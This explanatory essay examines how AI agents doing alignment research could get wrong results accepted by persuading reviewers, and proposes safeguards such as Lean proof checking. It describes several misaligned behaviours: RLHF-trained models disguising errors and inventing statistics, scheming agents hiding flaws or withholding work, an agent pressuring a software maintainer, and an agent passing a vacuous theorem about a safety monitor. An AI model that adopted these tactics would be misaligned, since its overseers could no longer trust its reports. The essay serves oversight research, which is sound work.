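# Limiting reliance on AI persuasion in alignment research

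## What does it mean to accept alignment research because an AI was convincing?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Researchers train models to lie less, build tests that catch models cheating, study what happens inside a model when it misbehaves, and assess whether a new model is safe enough to release. Part of this work is now done by automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents (language models that run programs and work through many steps on their own) that carry out tasks such as proposing methods, writing code and running experiments. Someone then has to decide which of their results to believe, and the agents, which are very good at explaining, supply a rationale with each one.

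Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026, he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard training and evaluation jobs mostly by itself, and doing most of the reading of transcripts (logs of what other models did during tests). By August, AI agents were also choosing methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents search the literature, propose a way to train a fault out of a model, run the training and try to beat their last score. People still set the targets and make the overall judgement about safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect this division of work to shift until human researchers resemble a funding body that reviews the results of its grants (*Automated Alignment is Harder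 Than You Think*, UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

Laboratories want these agents because they worry that alignment research will fall behind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that AI models now help build their successors and that alignment has to keep up. Human researchers are few. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number working full-time on catastrophic AI risk at roughly 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and at about six times that by 2025. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #193* quoted a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

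In 2022 Leike proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment. Instead of trying to solve the whole problem themselves, people would build one AI system, aligned well enough for the job, that speeds up research on aligning its successors. This system need not be smarter than the best human experts. Joe Carlsmith adopts the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where the goal is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this more modest system, and that they might be able to build the modest system even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. But Leike's proposal also assumes that people can recognise good alignment work, perhaps with AI help, and AI persuasion calls that assumption into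 question.

### Three grounds for believing a result

Persuasion here means any effect of an AI's words on what a reader believes, whether or not the claim is true and whether or not the AI intends the effect. This is broader than the everyday sense, since it includes both a clear explanation of a true theorem and a confident summary of a botched experiment. Persuasion is not bad in itself, but being convinced of something false feels the same as being convinced of something true.

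Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model lie less, and that the improvement will carry over to larger models. The head of a research team might accept the report because she read it and found its argument convincing. She might accept it because she checked the claim by running the trained model on a test the agent had never seen, and found that the rate of lying fell. Or she might trust the process that produced the report, for example because her colleagues verified the agent's last twenty reports and found nineteen of them sound.

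Carlsmith makes a similar distinction, but with two categories: "output-focused" evaluation of the work itself and "process-focused" evaluation of where it came from. To judge a textbook on string theory, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics or can rely on the professors' reputation and the peer review. Being convinced by the work and running a check on it are both output-focused, but they need to be separated here because a well-written paper can sway a reader without changing a test score.

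In practice people mix these grounds, often without noticing. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is evidence only because the detective assumes that Bob could not make up a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence he could, and the same alibi would prove very little. Readers of research also rely on background evidence about their colleagues. They usually have decent grounds for thinking that a colleague is trying to get the answer right, but Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to come by for an AI. So the same argument, word for word, can deserve less acceptance from an AI than from a colleague.

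Trusting a process is also risky, because the nineteen good reports came from cases that someone could verify, and the later report that matters may be one that nobody can. Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation, meaning how well an AI's behaviour on work that people can evaluate predicts its behaviour on work they can't.

### Which research leaves room for persuasion

How far a reader can rely on checks depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts reliably agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer.

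A fuzzy task can be easy. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people judge it well. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would average out random mistakes, but reviewers who share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong answer. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted without evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

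Alignment research has a disproportionate number of such tasks. Researchers trying to improve a capability can usually measure it, but they cannot release a powerful model to find out whether it would do serious harm. Instead, they measure proxies (tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, signals from inside the network) and judge what the results imply about how the powerful model would behave once released. Combining many such judgements into one safety assessment is another fuzzy task.

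Even tasks that look crisp require judgement. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour. The agent has to pick which behaviours to look for, construct the situations, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argues that if small judgement calls are needed throughout the work, double-checking them all is impractical.

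Leike is more relaxed. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025, but he thinks automation can achieve a lot without them because researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which has a standard score. He adds that decisions based on research taste take very little of his team's time. That may well be true, but time is a poor measure of risk, since deciding that the evidence is good enough to release a model takes little time compared with producing it.

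Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, and his three kinds give a better map of where persuasion has room to work:

- In "number go up" research, people ask whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved. Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an alignment example.
- In normal science, people ask whether someone ran the experiment well, whether the hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts next. Carlsmith puts mathematics here too, since the methods for checking it are strong. His alignment examples include the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models became notably misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Researchers can disagree about why that happens, but rival explanations predict different results, so they can run another experiment.
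- In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other was research of this kind.

Carlsmith categorizes research by how it can be evaluated, however deep the thinking behind it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because others could test its predictions. Work can also change category over time, as ideas like debate did when experiments on them became possible. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical kinds of research, because humans have a strong record of telling good empirical work from bad. He is much less optimistic about conceptual research, given how long disagreements last in philosophy, futurism and politics. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

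In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on making particular AI systems more aligned. He groups the design of benchmarks, the standard tests that produce the scores, with conceptual research because it depends on judgement, although in current practice it is mixed up with empirical work. This makes "number go up" somewhat less reassuring, because even though an agent cannot raise a score through persuasion, it (or a person) can still persuade a reader that the score measures honesty.

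### What a convincing error costs

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that a check lets through. The check can be a computer program or a person reading a report. A short calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this rate matters so much.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's proposals are correct, and that reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones. Write *f* for the false acceptance rate. The probability that an accepted proposal is correct is then

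(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*).

Of 1,000 proposals, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. Reviewers accept 180 of the correct ones regardless of *f*, so the share of accepted proposals that are correct depends on how many wrong ones they also accept.

| False acceptance rate | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
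| 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 60% | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| 1% | 180 | 8 | 96% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values. In the middle row, the reviewers still accept 90% of correct proposals, but nearly three quarters of what they accept is wrong. If they also accepted 90% of wrong proposals, their approval would carry no information, and an accepted proposal would have the original 20% chance of being correct.

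With *f* at 10%, getting better at recognizing correct proposals hardly helps. Even if reviewers accepted all of them, the share of accepted proposals that are correct would rise only from 69% to 71%. A better agent helps more. If half of its proposals were correct, that share would be 90%. A stricter check that accepts 1% of wrong proposals and only half of the correct ones would raise it to 93%, but would reject 100 correct proposals in every 1,000 reviewed.

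Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the result will be used for. Most sciences can tolerate a fair number of wrong papers because later work exposes the errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, since an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with capabilities research, where a mistake typically leads to a failed training run and another attempt. For minor results about small models, a high false acceptance rate wastes some weeks of work. The case for strict rules is strongest for results that inform a decision to release or trust a powerful system.

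### Honest error and deliberate deception

An AI can produce wrong results through honest error or through scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Both matter, but most of the argument for limiting persuasion depends only on honest error. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even without scheming, because developers train agents partly on human approval. Where approval and correctness differ, that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Models already produce compelling but false mathematical proofs, and Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

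Checks have to meet a higher standard if an AI is scheming. As Carlsmith notes, a code review that catches every accidental bug may still miss one that the programmer deliberately hid. A scheming AI could also withhold good research that it is able to do, and no rule about which results to accept can help with that.

### Four safeguards

The safeguards in the following sections all aim to lower the false acceptance rate by making acceptance depend on something besides whether the reader is convinced.

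- A laboratory can require machine-checkable deliverables: research outputs, such as formal proofs or runnable code with tests, that a program can accept or reject without reading the AI's explanation.
- It can give the work to a critic model, a separate AI model whose task is to find faults in it.
- It can set up a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge.
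- It can let the AI propose experiments but not state conclusions, so that people interpret the data themselves.

Critics and debaters, used as safeguards, also rely on persuasion. They expose the person who decides to more arguments, which helps only if those arguments make that person more likely to believe what is true.

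## How easily can an AI convince people of wrong research?

Developers commonly train language models to give answers people approve of, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. No step checks whether an answer is true, so training can leave mistakes that raters miss uncorrected, or even make them more common.

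Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would call it correct, and what the reward model predicts. RLHF directly raises only the reward model's prediction. Because the reward model is trained on human judgments, it tends to miss the same errors people miss, so a model that learns to exploit the reward model may also learn to fool people.

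A made-up example shows how little training on reviewers' approval favours honest improvement. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, of which 50 are sound, 40 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound reports, 10% of those with an obvious mistake and 80% of those with a subtle one. Training on approval will get rid of the obvious mistakes, but the agent could learn either to repair them or to disguise them as subtle ones. Reviewers would accept 89 reports if it repaired all 40 mistakes and 85 if it disguised them.

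| | Reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | False acceptance rate | Chance that an accepted report is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57 | 12 of 50 | 24% | 79% |
| Obvious mistakes repaired | 89 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 91% |
| Obvious mistakes disguised | 85 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 53% |

Approval rises from 57 to 89 if training repairs the mistakes and to 85 if it disguises them, so disguising mistakes earns almost as much reward as repairing them. If disguising them is easier to learn, training will probably produce that instead. The false acceptance rate is 80% in both cases, so a rise in that rate doesn't always mean the AI has learned to disguise mistakes. After repairs, the rate is high only because the few remaining errors are hard to catch. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how often the work is correct as well as how often reviewers accept it.

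### The counting argument

People who are optimistic about automating alignment research often reply that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, a digital signature is very hard to forge but easy for anyone to verify. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to check than to produce. In the comments on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, readers of Leike's 2022 proposal argued about whether this is true of alignment research.

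One commenter argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, almost all are bad. Actually being good is an extra, complicated requirement, and in such a large space each requirement of that kind exponentially reduces the number of documents that qualify.

Another commenter illustrated the idea by supposing that 2<sup>200</sup> possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and that 2<sup>100</sup> of them are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of picking a correct one, and 2<sup>100</sup> is a 31-digit number. The system needs 100 "bits" of selection towards truth, where each bit halves the options, and selecting more strongly for a promising appearance cannot provide them. Longer scrutiny would help. The same line of argument included a guess that 2<sup>250</sup>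 ideas would persuade a leading researcher who thinks for a day, and 2<sup>150</sup> would persuade one who thinks for five years. If 2<sup>100</sup> ideas are correct, five years of thought would still leave about a quadrillion persuasive ideas for each correct one.

An early objection in the thread was that the argument applies just as well to human authors. Almost everything a person could write that looks like good alignment work would be bad, yet people sometimes write good proposals. Defenders of the argument answered that a human author can observe her own thinking and so trust the process behind a proposal. Human proposals contain honest mistakes that nobody has selected for looking right.

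That is a good answer, but it no longer relies on counting. No author, human or AI, picks documents at random, so it matters how the author came to write this one. The counting argument does show that approval alone cannot steer a system towards truth. It doesn't show that AI proposals will be bad, since selection for truth could come from elsewhere, such as training on tasks with known answers. Another commenter suggested that a model trained only to imitate the current range of human alignment research would make convincing errors about as often as the field does now. Some of that protection is lost if developers also train the model to score well with reviewers.

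A second objection was that the counting argument implies reviewers' skill makes almost no difference until they are nearly perfect, which the argument's main opponent in the thread found obviously wrong. The opponent conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but expected that to change quickly in long evaluations where well-informed critics point out holes. Both sides agreed that their disagreement depended on this point, but neither had data.

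In his reply, Leike conceded that unaided humans probably couldn't avoid accepting bad proposals. He worried less about them rejecting good ones, because a laboratory can use more computing power to generate more. His optimism rested on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Another commenter noted that nobody knew how soon the assistance itself would start to reward proposals for looking good rather than being good.

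Using cryptography as a test case, a sceptic guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what makes such a system secure, which would mean that most of the work was in learning to evaluate. The other side replied that recognising an attack on a cipher is still easier than inventing one. These claims can both be true, because people can try an attack once someone describes it, but they can't run a test that shows no further attacks exist. Similarly, readers can check a specific objection to a piece of research, but they mostly have to take a claim that it has no flaws on trust.

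### Training on approval, before and after

Wen and colleagues tested the mechanism on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and about 34 tests determined whether the program was correct.

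The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small even for 2024. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model that imitated human judgements on this task and the other with a general reward model built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

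They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The results cover 250 questions for each task.

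| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The researchers also calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a shrinking pool of easy errors. Training seems to have made errors harder to spot much more than it reduced them. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance.

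We can estimate how such a change would affect a research team by using the task-specific reading numbers in the earlier calculation, where 20% of proposals are correct and reviewers accept 90% of those. At a false acceptance rate of 41.0%, an accepted proposal has a 35% chance of being correct. At 65.1%, reviewers accept more proposals, but the chance that an accepted one is correct falls to 26%.

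The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's code was tangled and had fewer helper functions, so its logic was harder to follow and reviewers had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of those tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. In the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented statistics that reviewers found authoritative.

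The programming result partly follows from how the model was rewarded. A model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests, and reviewers who rely on simple tests will then approve its programs. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by showing that it matched human judgements (correlation 0.59) almost as closely as human judgements matched each other (0.63). That is a fair defence of the reward as a stand-in for hurried reviewers, but a weaker one for careful reviewers. The reading experiment with Chatbot Arena votes is stronger evidence, because nobody designed that reward signal around these reviewers' weaknesses.

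In a further comparison, the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead of apparent correctness. Those models became correct more often, and their errors misled people much less. This bears on the counting argument because RLHF had made errors more convincing through a reward shaped by people's weaknesses, not simply by optimising the model, and a better check of correctness reduced the problem.

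### Wrong proofs in front of experts

Wen and colleagues' reviewers were competent but hurried, and they were not judging research. *Gödel Test* (Feldman and Karbasi, 2025) is closer to the case of an expert reading an AI's work. Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, five mathematical conjectures from their own field, submodular maximisation. The field studies how to choose the best collection of items when items can partly substitute for one another (a tablet is worth less to someone who already has a computer). They intended the problems to be simple enough for a strong student to solve within a day. They gave the model a short description of each problem and one or two related papers, but no hints, and then checked its proofs in detail.

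GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems. For one of these, its result differed from the one the two mathematicians had conjectured, and they checked and found that the model was right. Its proofs for the other two problems were wrong but "initially appeared plausible and even convincing", and only close examination showed how deep the flaws were.

In one of the failures, GPT-5 proposed the same algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analysed it incorrectly. The two researchers came to suspect that the algorithm may not be enough to solve the problem. A reader who sees an AI reach the answer she already expected has less reason to look for mistakes in its reasoning, so the argument can persuade her even if it is plainly written.

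Their notes on the first problem, where the proof was essentially right, show what close examination involves. GPT-5 cited a "standard mask bound", a term neither of them had heard, though the result it was meant to supply was correct. It also used an inequality without stating the condition under which it holds, and left out one of the properties another step needed. These flaws didn't invalidate the proof, but an expert has to stop at each one to work out whether it is a slip in presentation or a gap in the argument, and the two look the same on a quick reading.

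This is encouraging for mathematics, since experts who read carefully did find the errors. Five problems are far too few to estimate an error rate, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so we can learn little from the study about how often a current system gets a proof wrong. We can learn more about how long it takes to be sure a proof is right. Feldman and Karbasi kept to five conjectures and one model because checking took so much time, and they could not keep up with an agent that writes fifty proofs overnight.

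### Persuasion by volume

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion concern politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

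AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and prepared for about eight hours each. Forty-three of them then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

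The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. This correlation does not prove that the claims persuaded people, but the results from the slowed-down AI also suggest that they did.

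Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

In the fourth study, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

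These figures do not carry over to experts judging research. Changing your mind about a policy or giving 21 pence more to charity is not necessarily a mistake. The participants were also online volunteers who talked to a stranger for a quarter of an hour about something they had little reason to investigate, whereas an alignment researcher can ask for the data, rerun the code and take a week to decide. Knowledge may also offer some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But that difference is small, and both groups were members of the public, so we can't infer from it how a specialist would fare.

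The finding about volume seems more likely to carry over to research than the size of the effect. An agent can attach twenty pages of analysis to a weak result with almost no effort, and a reviewer with an afternoon can check only a fraction of the claims. A laboratory could limit the length of the reports its agents submit, and the slowed-down AI gives some reason to think this would help. But research reports need details that a political chat does not, and a short report may leave out the detail that would expose a mistake. A better rule would probably limit the length of the argument but keep the data and code complete.

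Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policies and answered again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This decline is reassuring for politics, but it helps very little when a laboratory is deciding whether to release a model, because the laboratory may act on the report within days.

AI agents' attempts to persuade people are no longer limited to experiments. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to give in.

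### When an explanation helps

Asking the AI to explain itself more fully will not necessarily help. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept an AI's answer only when it lets them verify that answer. If an AI says that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication. If it says that it applied a standard test and the number failed, the reader learns what the AI claims to have done but cannot tell from that whether the answer is right. The explanation may still reassure her, and this can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

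Wen and colleagues' reading task illustrates this idea, although they did not set out to test it. Every answer came with an argument, often with quotations from the passage. The reviewers had the passage and could in principle check everything, but they had only three minutes for a text that takes most people much longer to read carefully. The trained model also selected real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. These were hard to judge even for reviewers who went back to the passage, because they had to know what the rest of the text said to discover that a quotation was misleading.

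A research report can mislead readers by leaving out results. For example, a graph can show exactly what the agent measured while the report omits six other runs in which the effect disappeared. A reader who doesn't know about those runs won't learn of them from an explanation of the graph, but she could find them in a complete log if she has time to read it or a program that can search it.

Code offers a more hopeful example. When the original model in the programming task divided a wrong program into small, clearly named functions, reviewers could find the faulty one. That structure served as a good explanation, though nobody had asked for one. RLHF made it rarer because the reward depended only on whether the program passed. Developers could reward readable structure too, but unless they made sure it helped reviewers find errors, they would be training a model to write wrong programs that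 look tidy.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often alignment researchers accept wrong results from an AI. The closest test of this would give researchers a mix of sound and unsound AI-written reports, with their usual time and tools, and count how many of the unsound ones they accept. It would also need a comparison group that received the same results without the AI's explanation, to show whether the errors came from persuasion or from the difficulty of judging the research.

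Someone has to know which reports are wrong before the experiment starts. The organisers can check this for crisp tasks by running tests that the agent never saw, but there may be no agreed standard for counting mistakes on fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether evidence from a small model applies to a larger one.

The organisers could plant errors, but planted errors may differ from those that training produces. An earlier research team had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a detector that used the model's internal signals separated good programs from bad almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried this detector on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Human reviewers work differently, but they too might catch every planted mistake and miss the ones that an agent learned to make because earlier reviewers had missed them.

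## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Unlike Feldman and Karbasi, it can keep up with an agent that writes fifty proofs a night, and its result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the proof convincing. AI companies mostly use one called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Someone first has to state the claim in Lean's language. Here is the claim that if two statements *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold, followed by its proof:

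```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement, in which `h` names the assumption that *p* and *q* both hold. The second line is the proof term, an expression that builds a proof of the conclusion from the assumptions. It pairs the right half of `h`, a proof of *q*, with the left half, a proof of *p*.

In Lean, a statement is a type, like the types for whole numbers and text in other programming languages, and a proof is a value of that type. To check a proof, Lean computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement. If the author had put the two halves in the wrong order, there would be a proof of *p* where a proof of *q* is required, and Lean would reject the file.

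Proof terms for serious mathematics are enormous, so people and AI systems usually write tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction" that make Lean build the term. Tactics are complicated programs and can have bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term from scratch. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. If a buggy tactic or a guessing AI produces a wrong term, time is wasted, but a correct kernel will reject the term.

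The AI's explanation doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts its proof. For the claim exactly as the file states it, the false acceptance rate is close to zero, and it doesn't rise as the AI gets better at sounding right. Training on human approval taught Wen and colleagues' models to make errors harder to spot, but a gap in a proof term fails the kernel's check even if a person would miss it. To get a bad result accepted, an agent would have to exploit a fault in the checking software or get people to accept the wrong statement.

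### What the reader still has to trust

A reader who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it still relies on:

- the statement, which has to mean what she thinks it means
- the definitions of the terms in the statement, which may sit in other files
- the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof (an AI could simply add the theorem itself as an axiom)
- the kernel, since a bug there could let a false proof through
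- the build, meaning the files, libraries and computer that took part in the check.

Software can do most of the checking of axioms, kernel and build. A tool called Comparator takes the statement from a file that people control and the proof from a file that the AI wrote. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit three standard axioms and offer a second kernel as an extra check. Checking against the list of permitted axioms also catches `sorry`, a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof to fill later.

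Comparator's documentation warns users not to compile the AI's file beforehand, because Lean files can run programs while Lean processes them, and the AI's file might tamper with the one that holds the statement. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes a stricter arrangement that checks each submission in a fresh, isolated environment with no network connection. Such precautions are probably excessive if the only concern is honest mistakes, but they make sense if the AI might be scheming.

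According to Lean's reference manual, Lean's checks are meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. Comparator does not check that correspondence.

### A true theorem about nothing

Suppose a laboratory has a monitor, a program that reads a model's outputs and flags dangerous ones, and wants to know that it catches every harmful output. An agent returns this file:

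```lean
def Flagged (monitor : String → Bool) (output : String) : Prop :=
  monitor output = true

def Harmful (monitor : String → Bool) (output : String) : Prop :=
  Flagged monitor output

theorem every_harmful_output_is_flagged
    (monitor : String → Bool) (output : String)
    (h : Harmful monitor output) : Flagged monitor output :=
  h
```

Lean accepts the proof at once, and the proof is valid. The agent has defined "harmful" as "flagged by the monitor", so the theorem amounts to the claim that every flagged output is flagged. This is true of any monitor, even one that never flags anything, since under this definition no output would then be harmful. An honest agent could easily write this file too, if it needed a definition of harm and the monitor's verdict was the only one available.

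The trick is obvious in ten lines of code, but in a large project the faulty definition may be several files away. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) collects real cases from the revision histories of Lean projects. In one, a theorem from statistics concerned a series of random gains and losses, each with an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. The project's definition wrongly required each gain or loss to be known beforehand too. A known quantity with an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only series in which every gain and loss is zero. Lean accepted the theorem, and the developers later repaired the definition.

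The sensible rule is for people to write, or at least audit, the statements and definitions, while the AI may write the proofs. This saves a great deal of reading. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 items, but a reviewer checking the theorem's meaning needs to look at only 14 of them.

People also have to reread the theorem's statement after the proof is finished. When an agent gets stuck, the easiest fix is often to add an assumption to the theorem, and the proof may then compile but cover much less than the laboratory asked for. Keeping the statement in a file that the agent cannot edit prevents this, but it also stops the agent from correcting a statement that people got wrong.

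### How often formal statements miss their meaning

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers into Lean and could revise statements while proving them. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared the finished statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7%) faithful. Lean had also accepted complete proofs of the other 21.

People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, then had AI models search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. They also found that another seven theorems were false as originally published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements,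 had merged 511 fixes to misformalised statements by October 2026.

The two projects handled different material and used different reviewers, so we can't conclude from them that AI systems translate better than people. But a statement written by an expert still needs an independent audit, and AI can help by flagging specific problems for people to check, such as a missing condition in a particular line.

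Qiu and colleagues tested how well models judge whether a formal statement matches an informal claim. They assembled 197 pairs of informal claims and formal versions, of which 110 did not match. They looked for cases with a history of repairs, so this proportion doesn't show how common mismatches are in general. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. That figure and the model's other reported score imply that it accepted 18 of the 110 mismatches, a false acceptance rate of about 16%, and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 good translations.

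If the same rates held for the 494 statements in *Paper2Lean*, the model would flag about 105 of them. About 18 of those would be faulty, and the model would miss three or four faulty statements among the 389 it passed. That would save reviewers a lot of work, but they would still face roughly five false alarms for every real one. The true figures might be worse, because Qiu and colleagues graded the models against answers proposed by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. People reviewed only the cases where Astra was unsure, so the score won't reflect mistakes that the two models share.

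*OpenFrontiers* has one AI reviewer compare the formal statement with its source clause by clause, while another looks for a loophole that makes the statement easy to prove or refute. The second reviewer would expose the monitor theorem immediately, since its whole proof is the letter `h`. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that limits the damage a mistaken reviewer can do. A language model judges whether a statement matches the paper, and an ordinary program separately checks whether the repository proves it. The model's mistakes can make a statement look more faithful than it is, but they can't make an unproved statement count as proved.

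### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after being given roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Lean versions cover roughly 42% of the main results, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), described the manuscripts as raw research data.

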